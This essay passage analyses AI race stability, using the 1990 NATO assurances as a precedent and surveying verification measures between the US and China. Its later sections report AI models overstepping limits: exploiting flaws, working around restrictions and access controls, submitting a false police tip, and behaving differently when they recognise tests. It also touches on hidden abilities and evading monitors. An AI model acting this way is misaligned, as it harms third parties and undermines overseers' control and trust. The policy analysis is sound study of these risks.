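### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that deterrence and stability depend less on the actual pace of AI progress than on what leaders believe about it. Frelinger and Mueller see a danger in an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first country to develop human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

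Mazarr, who accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, found little sign of this expectation in China. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage and saw the competition as gradual, with putting AI to use mattering as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use a powerful system built by a private laboratory.

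Beliefs about whether superintelligence would upset the nuclear balance can change quickly. Chinese analysts can read the American forecasts of November 2026 and hear American leaders say they intend to win the race. The leading state can avoid encouraging the belief that superintelligence would upset the balance, even though it can't prove otherwise.

### How doubt lowers the assurance needed

Doubt makes a rival easier to reassure, as Patell and Guest observed, and the earlier example can show how much easier. Fighting now was worth 3 to the rival. Let q be the probability, in its view, that its chance of winning will fall to 0.05 next year instead of staying at 0.40. After a collapse it can expect nothing. If it stays strong, it can insist on terms worth 3 from next year on, or 2.7 today. If the leading state concedes a share x of this year's prize, peace is worth

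x + 2.7 × (1 − q)

The rival holds back if this is at least 3, so x has to be at least 0.3 + 2.7q. The leading state cannot give away more than the whole prize, so x can be at most 1, which limits q to about 26 percent, as mentioned earlier. Below that limit, the rival doesn't have to believe any promise about what happens after a collapse.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of collapse | Share of this year's prize it needs | Share of each later prize it needs after a collapse |
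|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | None |
| 10% | 0.57 | None |
| 20% | 0.84 | None |
| 26% | About 1 | None |
| 50% | 1 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 22% |

Above 26 percent, the rival again needs a promise that the leading state will be tempted to break, though a smaller one than if the collapse were certain. At 50 percent, the rival needs 14 percent of each later prize, just under the 15 percent that the leading state could credibly concede under Powell's assumption.

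Two moderate doubts can bring a rival under the limit. A government might accept the middle of the AI Futures Project's range and see a 50 percent chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. If it also thinks Fearon has an even chance of being right about nuclear deterrence, it might put the risk of collapse at 25 percent. If it gives Fearon only a 40 percent chance, the risk rises to 30 percent, and the government needs a credible promise of about 4 percent of each later prize.

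The 26 percent limit applies when the rival would lose only its share of future prizes in a collapse. If the rival also expects to lose something worth 10, as much as the whole stream of prizes, the limit falls to about 6 percent. A government that believes its survival is at stake may therefore need more than concessions today, even if it thinks a collapse is unlikely.

The rival also has a reason to exaggerate its fear. A rival that privately puts the risk at 10 percent will settle for 0.57 of this year's prize, but it could get almost all of the prize by convincing the leading state that it believes the risk is 25 percent. The leading state has to judge how much of the fear is real, and if it offers too little, the rival may attack.

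## The 1990 assurances on NATO enlargement

In 1990 the United States and West Germany gave the Soviet Union a series of assurances, and less than two years later the Soviet Union broke up. The case resembles the worked example, in which a state accepts a promise and then becomes too weak to enforce it. But in the example both sides know what the promise is, while historians who have read the records of the 1990 talks still disagree about what was promised.

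The talks were about German unification, which West Germany wanted after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. West Germany belonged to NATO, the American-led military alliance, and East Germany belonged to the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, could obstruct unification because he had a large army in East Germany and because the Soviet Union, like the United States, Britain and France, still had legal rights over Germany from the Second World War. Western leaders wanted him to accept a united Germany inside NATO.

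### What Western leaders said in February 1990

West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, made the first offer in a speech at Tutzing, in Bavaria, at the end of January. According to historian Mark Kramer's *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), Genscher said that a united Germany would belong to NATO but NATO's jurisdiction would not extend to the eastern part. He had not cleared the speech with the chancellor, Helmut Kohl.

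In private, Genscher went further. On February 6 he told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that his wish not to extend NATO applied to other states as well as East Germany. If Poland left the Warsaw Pact one day, he said, the Russians needed some assurance that it would not join NATO the next. The FCO's *Secretary of State's Call on Herr Genscher* (1990), the British account of the meeting, records his remarks.

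James Baker, the American secretary of state, took a version of Genscher's idea to Moscow. On February 9, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), he told Gorbachev that if American troops stayed in a Germany that was part of NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". Later in the meeting, Baker asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one with ties to NATO and assurances that NATO's jurisdiction would not move east. He said Gorbachev did not have to answer.

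In the Soviet account, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Gorbachev answered that the leadership would think it over, but that broadening NATO's zone was "not acceptable". Baker replied, "We agree with that." Kramer translates Gorbachev's word as "undesirable". The stronger translation, "not acceptable", is probably right, because Baker used "unacceptable" when he described the conversation to Kohl in a letter quoted in the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion*.

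Gorbachev did not accept the offer, and he never asked for it in writing. According to the American record, he told Baker not to ask him for "a bottom line right now". Baker was tentative too, saying that the Germans had not yet agreed and that someone might find a better approach.

Kohl met Gorbachev the next day. In the Soviet record, *From the One-on-One Conversation of M. S. Gorbachev with H. Kohl* (1990), Kohl says that NATO "should not expand its scope". In the West German record, which Kramer quotes, he refers specifically to the territory of East Germany. Gorbachev did not pursue the point in either version. He was still arguing for a united Germany outside both alliances.

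By then Washington was abandoning Baker's wording. Officials at the National Security Council saw that NATO could hardly defend only half of a member country. They persuaded President George H. W. Bush to write to Kohl on February 9 proposing a "special military status" for East Germany within NATO. Baker's letter, with the old wording, reached Kohl at about the same time, so Kohl had two American positions to choose from when he met Gorbachev.

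Bush and Kohl settled on the new position at Camp David two weeks later. Bush said the Soviets could not dictate Germany's relationship with NATO. "We prevailed and they didn't," he told Kohl, according to the White House's *Meeting with Helmut Kohl, Chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1990). Kohl expected Moscow to want something in return, and Bush replied that Kohl had deep pockets.

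### What the September treaty contained

In May, Baker brought Gorbachev nine assurances. They included talks on deeper cuts to armies in Europe, a German commitment not to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and time for Soviet troops to leave Germany. Soviet officials had heard each of them before, but Baker thought they would have more political effect as a package. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, later wrote that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany". Gorbachev finally conceded German membership of NATO in talks with Kohl in July.

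The two Germanys and the four wartime victors signed a treaty on September 12, 1990. Until Soviet troops left in 1994, Article 5 allowed only those troops and German units outside NATO's command in the former East Germany. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign troops could not. The treaty contains no commitment about Poland, Hungary or any other country joining NATO.

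Germany promised economic help in separate agreements that autumn, partly to pay for the Soviet withdrawal. Kramer reports that Germany kept all these promises, although they became a heavy burden.

### From Yeltsin's objections to Russia's demands in 2021

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, sent mixed signals about NATO. In Warsaw in August 1993, he acknowledged countries' right to choose their own alliances, which some took as consent to enlargement. But in a September 15 letter to President Clinton, he expressed unease about enlargement and argued for a security system covering all of Europe. Just Security's *A NATO Promise Not to Enlarge*, by an American diplomat who had been in Baker's delegation in 1990, notes that Yeltsin appealed to the "spirit" of the German treaty but mentioned no promise about new members.

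The following month Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told Yeltsin about the Partnership for Peace, a military cooperation program open to all the former Warsaw Pact countries. Christopher also mentioned NATO membership as a longer-term possibility. But Yeltsin came away thinking that the partnership would replace enlargement, according to the National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded NATO*. This was another spoken assurance that the two sides understood differently. By late 1994 Washington was moving toward enlargement, and on December 5 Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace" in front of Clinton and other leaders at a summit in Budapest. The National Security Archive (2021) blames the outburst partly on Clinton's attempt to enlarge NATO and befriend Russia at the same time.

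Yeltsin eventually settled for limits on what NATO would do in its new member countries. In the NATO-Russia Founding Act, which he signed in May 1997, NATO stated that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons there. The act placed no limit on who could join. According to bne IntelliNews's *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*, Yeltsin had told Clinton two months earlier that there was "no other solution for today". Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Seven more countries followed in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union.

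Just Security dates Vladimir Putin's first public complaint about a broken assurance to February 2007, seven years into his presidency. In 2002 he said Ukraine's relations with NATO were a matter for those two partners, and in 2005 he said Russia would respect the Baltic states' choice. His earlier silence about any assurance suggests he did not see the 1990 talks as a binding promise, though a government that wants good relations may also keep a grievance to itself.

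In December 2021, with its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia published two draft agreements that would have ruled out further eastward enlargement of NATO. They would also have required NATO's older members to remove any forces they had sent to eastern Europe since May 27, 1997, the date of the Founding Act. Putin said he needed legal guarantees because the West had not kept its verbal ones. He admitted that even legal guarantees might fail, saying that the United States easily withdraws from treaties that no longer suit it. The United States and NATO refused to rule out new members, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

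### The historians' dispute

Kramer argues that nobody made a pledge about countries beyond Germany. The February conversations were about Germany's future, and he finds no sign that Gorbachev was thinking about other countries. At a meeting with his advisers on January 26, Gorbachev said he could drag out unification for at least several years. He expected the Warsaw Pact to survive and a united Germany to stay outside NATO. Kramer finds no eastern European official who hinted at closer ties with NATO before Hungary's foreign minister did on February 20. In the months of negotiation that followed, Soviet officials never asked for a ban on new members.

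Genscher's conversation with Hurd weakens part of this argument. Kramer writes that wider enlargement was not on the agenda in any NATO capital, but West Germany's foreign minister was discussing Polish membership three days before Baker met Gorbachev. Since Genscher was talking to an ally, though, the conversation is evidence of his own thinking and doesn't show what the Soviet leaders understood.

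The historian Mary Sarotte also believes that Gorbachev never obtained a promise, and in their 2014 exchange of letters she and Kramer agreed that there had been no formal pledge. But she and some other scholars think that in February 1990 Western leaders briefly discussed an offer that may have covered eastern Europe. In their view, Western leaders soon withdrew it, but Soviet leaders may have believed that it still stood. Sarotte's book *Not One Inch* takes its title from Baker's remark (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024, *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*).

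Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, goes further, arguing that American officials repeatedly gave informal assurances against enlargement through the spring, summer and fall of 1990. They described a future in which NATO would stay where it was and the Soviet Union would have a place in Europe's security arrangements. In his view, such assurances are a normal part of diplomacy and can matter even without a signed text. He also finds evidence that the United States was misleading the Soviet Union by quietly preserving its freedom to expand its own role in Europe.

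Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, agrees that the Russians were not simply inventing a story, and finds the American assurances fairly explicit. But he does not think American leaders meant to deceive anyone, and he finds little evidence that Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, understood the assurances to cover all of eastern Europe. Garey (2021), in *Article Review 151*, takes him to mean that the records cannot settle whether there was an explicit promise about the region.

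Gorbachev's own statements do little to settle what he was promised. In 2009 he told the German newspaper Bild that Kohl, Baker and others had assured him NATO would not move a centimeter to the east. In October 2014 he told a Russian newspaper that NATO expansion "was not discussed at all" in those years. The Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2018), a German government academy, treats the second statement as his admission of the truth. But in the same interview Gorbachev said that enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received in 1990.

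The February exchange looks most like an offer that lapsed, since Gorbachev did not accept Baker's suggestion and Bush replaced it within days. Shifrinson's stronger claim depends on how much weight to give later statements about a cooperative Europe, which could have encouraged Soviet leaders to expect restraint without committing anyone to it.

The dispute does not settle who is responsible for later wars. In Maass and Shifrinson's *NATO Non-expansion and German Reunification* (2017), Richard Maass finds Shifrinson's evidence of an American offer substantial, but objects to mixing the question of what American leaders offered with questions about cause and blame. Russia could have had a real grievance about 1990 and still have had no right to invade Ukraine.

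### Why the assurance did not hold

The assurance may have failed because nobody wrote it down. The two sides' written promises from 1990 did much better. Germany paid what it owed, and the ban on foreign troops in eastern Germany outlived the Soviet Union. Without a text, Yeltsin could appeal only to the spirit of a treaty on another subject. But governments tend to sign promises they expect to keep. Washington dropped Baker's wording almost at once, so it would probably have refused to put a broader version in a treaty. The lack of a text may therefore have been a sign that the commitment was weak, rather than the reason it failed.

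Ukraine's experience shows that even a signed assurance can be broken. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept control over their use. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They signed the memorandum in Budapest on December 5, 1994, the same day Yeltsin gave his "cold peace" speech there. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

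The memorandum had no means of enforcement. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The signatories promised to ask the United Nations Security Council to help Ukraine if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. They also promised to consult each other if questions arose, but when Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, Russia's foreign minister did not take part. Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state and that Russia had signed nothing with it.

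| Assurance | Form | Cost of keeping it later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO will not move east (February 1990) | Spoken | High, because eastern European countries wanted to join | NATO enlarged |
| No foreign troops in eastern Germany (September 1990) | Treaty | Low | The ban outlived the Soviet Union |
| German economic help (autumn 1990) | Treaties and agreements | High, but due while Soviet troops were leaving | Germany paid |
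| Respect for Ukraine's borders (December 1994) | Signed memorandum | High for a Russia that wanted control of Ukraine | Russia broke it |

The assurance about NATO was also ambiguous in scope. "East" could mean East Germany or everything beyond it, and Genscher and Baker seem to have used similar words for different things. This ambiguity explains why the argument has lasted so long, and it probably made enlargement easier to defend, but it does not explain why NATO wanted to enlarge. Clear wording does not always prevent a breach either, since Russia broke its unambiguous promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

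A treaty can also leave room for argument. The 1990 treaty banned the deployment of foreign troops in eastern Germany, but its signatories let the German government interpret the word "deployed", taking everyone's security interests into account. In October 2024 Russia complained that a new naval headquarters in the eastern German city of Rostock broke the ban. Germany replied that it was a German headquarters with some foreign staff.

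Changes of leadership only partly explain the new policy on enlargement. Gorbachev lost power in 1991 and Bush in 1993, but Kohl was chancellor until 1998. He had told Gorbachev that NATO should not expand its scope, and he was still in office when NATO invited Poland to join. Bush had changed his position within days, without any change of government. Kramer believes that Bush's administration continued to oppose enlargement after the Soviet collapse and that Clinton's did too at first, but *Eastbound and down* (Shifrinson, 2020) traces American interest in enlargement to the Bush years. On either account, Clinton's arrival did not by itself produce the new policy.

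The collapse of Soviet power explains more. In early 1990 Gorbachev could still refuse to withdraw his army or give up his legal rights over Germany. By the end of 1994 Russia had done both, and the Warsaw Pact was gone. When Yeltsin said in 1997 that there was no other solution, he sounded like a leader who could no longer enforce better terms. This is the commitment problem again, but it does not explain everything. Bush dropped Baker's wording while the Soviet army was still in Germany, and the ban on foreign troops survived the collapse, presumably because it restricted NATO so little.

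The collapse also gave the countries between Germany and Russia a say in NATO enlargement. Kramer considers their governments, not the United States, the main force behind it. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia took no part in the 1990 negotiations and never agreed to stay out of NATO. Even a clear, signed American promise would have concerned what other countries could do, and American leaders would have had to keep turning those countries away to keep it.

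### What carries over to promises about AI

A rival that fears dominance should try to get what it wants before the leading state's AI succeeds. Gorbachev had the most influence while his troops were in Germany, and the German money arrived while those troops were leaving. For a rival today, access to chips or a working inspection system this year may be worth more than a promise of fair treatment after superintelligence.

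The rival should also be careful about what it gives up. Suppose Washington asked Beijing to close its most advanced AI projects and dismantle its means of sabotage in exchange for a signed promise never to interfere in Chinese affairs. Beijing could end up in Ukraine's position, with a clearly worded promise and much less ability to make Washington keep it. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine never had full control of the warheads it surrendered. Beijing would be worse off, since it would be giving up capabilities it could use.

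Vague wording in an AI agreement would cause the same trouble it did in 1990. A promise not to use AI for domination might or might not cover economic pressure, or cyberattacks that do no lasting damage. It might bind the American government but not a private company or an ally with its own AI project, much as the talks on Germany left out Poland. Negotiators also cannot foresee everything a superintelligence might do. Gorbachev's advisers did not plan for the end of the Warsaw Pact, which came less than 18 months after Baker's visit. An AI agreement could partly address this uncertainty by requiring new talks after certain events, such as the full automation of AI research.

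In other ways AI is a harder case. After Baker's remark, NATO took nine years to admit its first former Warsaw Pact countries, and it did so in public, so Russia had time to object and to bargain for the Founding Act. A leading state might break a promise about AI within weeks, inside a data center, before anyone outside noticed. Russia also kept its nuclear weapons, so it was never defenseless. If Fearon is wrong about nuclear deterrence, such weapons might not protect a rival facing superintelligence.

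No promise from Baker or any other Western leader would have preserved Soviet power, because the Soviet Union was falling apart largely for internal reasons. But a shift in power caused by AI would come mainly from the leading state's own project, so that state can also offer to slow the project down, limit it or open it to inspection.

A rival that fears loss of control can learn much less from the events of 1990. Soviet leaders worried about what NATO's members would choose to do, and nobody doubted that NATO would carry out their decisions. An AI system, however, might not carry out its makers' decisions.

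## Verified safety and shared oversight against fear of losing control

The assurance about NATO lost its force as Soviet power declined. A leading state has another reason to keep a promise to develop AI safely, because it will suffer too if it breaks the promise and loses control of its AI.

In the worked example about preventive war, the rival became too weak to punish a breach. But an AI that escaped human control would harm the state that built it, however strong that state had become. The leading state therefore has a reason to keep a safety promise even if its rival can no longer enforce it. This makes the promise partly self-enforcing, so the fear of loss of control is easier to answer than the fear of dominance.

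### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose the leading state gains 50 if it builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and loses 100 if control fails. If p is the chance of failure, the project is worth

50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

to the leading state. This is positive as long as p is below one in three. The rival also loses 100 if control fails, but it gains nothing if the project succeeds. For the rival the project is worth −100 × p, so it would prefer that nobody built the system, however small the risk. Both governments dread the same catastrophe, and they still disagree about every risk between zero and 33 percent.

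Fear of losing the race makes the leading state less careful. If it expects the rival to build a superintelligence instead, and counts that as a loss of 50, it will accept a risk of up to two in three. As its lead becomes more secure, it has less to fear from waiting, and the risk it will accept falls toward one in three. A growing lead may therefore make its promise to be careful easier to believe, even though it makes a promise not to dominate less credible.

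The leading state, however, acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent will go ahead even if its rival puts it at 40 percent. Developers already accept some risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A government that gains nothing from those models has no reason to accept even that small a risk.

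The two states can still strike a bargain. Suppose another year of safety work would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, which is worth 15 to the leading state and 10 to the rival. If the leading state would lose 20 by waiting, mostly because the rival might catch up, it won't wait, even though the extra year is worth 25 to the two states together. The rival could change this by slowing its own project for the same year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that without such an arrangement, a state that takes care alone will weaken its own industry and may still face the same hazards from other countries' AI.

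The rival therefore needs evidence that the leading state is as careful as the leading state's own interests suggest it should be. If the rival wants less risk than that level of care would leave, it also needs a say in the decision. The table lists five assurances, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Assurance | What the check covers | Who checks | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The leading state's account of an event that has already happened | The rival, using its own intelligence | Weaknesses in AI systems and in the organizations they affected |
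| Published safety rules | Whether developers follow the rules they announce | National regulators and outside reviewers | Little, if developers can redact their reports |
| Joint testing | How a model behaves on chosen tests | Testers from both states | What the model can do and what the testers worry about |
| Inspection of practice | How developers trained a declared model and how they monitor it | Inspectors, or software that both states have approved | Data, code and methods, unless a secure facility keeps them hidden |
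| Shared power to halt | Whether a training run or system has permission to continue | Officials from both states who hold the keys | Whatever the officials need to know to decide |

### Reporting incidents

The leading state can promise to tell the rival when something goes wrong. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss their encounters at sea. They find that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some value in them.

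Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, shows the kind of event such a channel must handle. It describes how Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

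In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information about a case. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description", although the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

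Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and no detective had seen it. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A government can't report incidents that its companies haven't noticed. Anthropic also had trouble finding more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that should have been offline. Anthropic found three of the cases in a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The fourth dated from January, but staff discovered it only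 in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Suppose a Claude model had instead broken into the website of a Chinese ministry. Chinese officials might have found the intrusion weeks before Anthropic did, traced it to an American data center and taken it for an attack. Washington would have had to explain that nobody had ordered it, and probably to hand over the transcript as evidence. Beijing would have had reason to be skeptical, because a government caught spying could also blame a runaway AI.

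For a channel to work in such a case, each government would have to require its developers to search for incidents and report them promptly. The governments would also need a way to describe an incident without exposing the victim to further attacks. Anthropic did not name the affected organizations for this reason, and because they asked it not to. A channel that covered only serious damage would miss every incident in the October disclosure. Those incidents matter because most of them involve what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A more capable model that did the same could cause much more harm.

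Governments may also hide what they know. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl meltdown. Even an honest report is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". If an AI escaped control quickly, the rival might receive the notice too late to act.

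### Publishing rules and sharing methods

A rival can learn in advance from published safety rules what the leading state's developers consider dangerous and what they intend to do about it. It then has to find out whether they follow the rules. Anthropic released its sabotage report with an independent review by METR. It removed some passages from the public version of a later risk report, on its model Claude Mythos Preview, but planned to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. A foreign government could find such outside review useful if it trusted the reviewers.

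However, reviewers get only limited information. A METR evaluator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how METR compiled its own report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show the companies that each question was clearly linked to that risk, so it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

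The rival could check the regulators instead of the companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions certifying national licensing agencies, and Harack and colleagues discuss an international body that would judge how fully each state had written agreed standards into its laws. Checking regulators would expose few secrets. But even if a state shows its laws and its record of enforcing them, it will find it hard to prove that it isn't secretly overriding them.

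States can also share ways of making AI safer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries exchange tools for dealing with narrowly defined technical risks, and postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until they have built some trust.

The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began to fit some of them with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. American officials described the general idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt it. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. It could explain the principle without revealing how to build the locks or the bombs.

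The Americans could not inspect Soviet weapons to see whether Moscow had adopted the idea, but they could expect it to be interested, because Soviet leaders also did not want anyone to fire their weapons without permission. The case is therefore a precedent for sharing safety methods with an adversary, but not for verifying that the adversary uses them. AI is a harder case because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful as a weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

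### Testing together

American companies already let at least one foreign government test their models. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

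The British testers published an important finding about the model, but their test caused the incident. If Chinese and American officials ran such a test together and the model attacked a hospital in a third country, each government might blame the other. They would need to keep the model off the internet and agree beforehand on who would be responsible for any damage. Britain is also an American ally, so its access to Mythos 5 does not show that an American company would give China the same access.

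Joint tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. Harack and colleagues treat any test of capabilities as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often keep discovering new abilities for months after its release. A dishonest developer could also train a model to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password, and the best methods for drawing out hidden abilities might not find it.

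A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes tests in which the model could attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the tests to show what the model would do in a real situation and chose not to report the full results. Nine months later the same model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

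### Inspecting how developers train and monitor AI

Inspectors can also look at how a developer made a model. Harack and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about a declared system, meaning one the state has acknowledged exists. A training plan contains the data, code and settings needed to reproduce the model. A training transcript is a complete record of the training, including the intermediate versions of the model. A proof of training is evidence that the training recorded in a particular transcript produced a particular model.

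These materials include some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that would let the leading state prove what it did without showing them to the rival:

1. Hardware in the leading state's data center produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix the contents of a file without revealing them.
2. The leading state brings the actual files to a neutral data center, which both states have inspected and continue to monitor.
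3. Software there compares the files with the earlier commitments, which exposes any substitution.
4. Programs that both states have examined check the files against the agreed rules and release only the result.

If the programs could not settle a question, human assessors might examine some of the material and report only yes or no. They would remember what they had seen, so the states might forbid them from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In the extreme case, they would have to live and work in isolation, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable.

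A rival that fears loss of control should insist on inspections before and during training, even if they reveal less than inspections afterwards. Inspectors who approve the training plan beforehand can prevent a dangerous run, but they cannot examine a model that does not yet exist. During training, they can watch for dangerous abilities, although the tests have to be fast and probably fully automatic. After training, they have the most evidence and the most time, but by then the developer may have lost control of the model.

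Much of this system does not exist. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centers, but could do so within a few years with a serious effort. Some of the necessary network hardware might take only months of concentrated work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) remains hopeful that new tools can make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, the tools could arrive after the time when a rival most needs them. Until the tools are ready, the two states would have to rely more on human inspectors, who can start sooner but learn more secrets.

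### Why practices are easier to verify than safety

An inspector who asks whether a developer used certain data or kept a monitoring system running is asking about something that either happened or did not. A claim that a system is safe covers more, because it means that the system will not escape control in any situation it may meet, including ones nobody has thought of. Harack and colleagues explain that, in general, a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence.

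Scientists also don't know enough about AI to settle the question. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states might ideally restrict dangerous development by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. But AI safety is still too poorly understood for this, so the paper focuses on limiting training compute instead.

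Inspectors could verify, for example, a company's promise about how it trains a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Many AI companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on this reasoning, because a model might learn to write what its trainers want to see and stop revealing what it intends to do. Planned Obsolescence notes that several companies have reported applying such pressure by accident. With access to the full training transcript, inspectors could find such a mistake even if the company had missed it.

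Inspectors can test monitoring by trying to get past it. In METR's first such test inside a company, a single employee spent three weeks on the work and had to avoid revealing anything to his own manager. A rival government could ask for a similar test. It would learn a good deal about how the monitoring fails, but that knowledge could also help its spies steal the model.

Verified safety practices can narrow a disagreement about risk, although a developer could follow every agreed rule and still lose control because the rules were inadequate. Suppose both governments believe that the risk is 2 percent if a developer follows a set of practices and 30 percent if it ignores them. In the earlier example, the leading state would accept either risk. Inspection would assure the rival that its expected loss is 2 rather than 30. The rival would still be unhappy about the 2, but it would have much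 less reason to attack.

Inspectors must also worry about systems that the leading state has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that some checks would miss large AI systems that the public never uses, including those doing unsafe research. Keeping track of chips can limit the computing power left for such projects.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further than inspection in a neutral data center. Under its "total research transparency", China and the United States would let each other see all their AI research, and any researcher could run almost any experiment that another could. The models would remain secured. If one side disliked something the other was doing, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Planned Obsolescence argues that compliance would then be almost trivial to check, because experts at competing companies could see violations.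 The evaluator admits that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead. A government that regards foreign inspectors as spies would be especially unlikely to agree.

### A shared power to halt

Inspection may convince the rival that a project is too dangerous without giving it any way to stop the project. A shared power to halt the project would give it one. Harack and colleagues describe AI hardware that works only with a valid license. The leading state could control the licenses while the rival watched, the rival could control them, or several parties could each hold part of a digital key.

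The arrangement depends on what happens when the two governments disagree. If both must agree to stop a system, the leading state can block a halt that the rival considers urgent. If either can stop it alone, the rival can shut down the leading state's AI during a war or a trade dispute. Harack and colleagues expect such international emergency powers to face extreme political challenges. They compare the danger of deadlock to that in the United Nations Security Council, where permanent members' vetoes make action rare.

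If either state could stop the project, they would also be in permanent conflict over how much risk to accept. In the example, a rival that gains nothing from success does best by refusing every license, so its power to halt would amount to a ban. It would accept a 5 percent risk only if success were worth at least about 5.3 to it. If success were worth 50 to it, it would accept the same risks as the leading state. The leading state therefore has little reason to share the power to halt unless it also gives the rival a stake in success.

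A compromise might let either state order a short pause for inspectors to investigate, but require both to agree to extend it. The rival could then respond to an emergency without being able to disable the leading state's AI for long. If the rival ordered pauses too often, the leading state could leave the arrangement. The leading state would have more to lose by leaving if some of its computing power were in neutral data centers, as Harack and colleagues suggest, because it could lose access to those chips.

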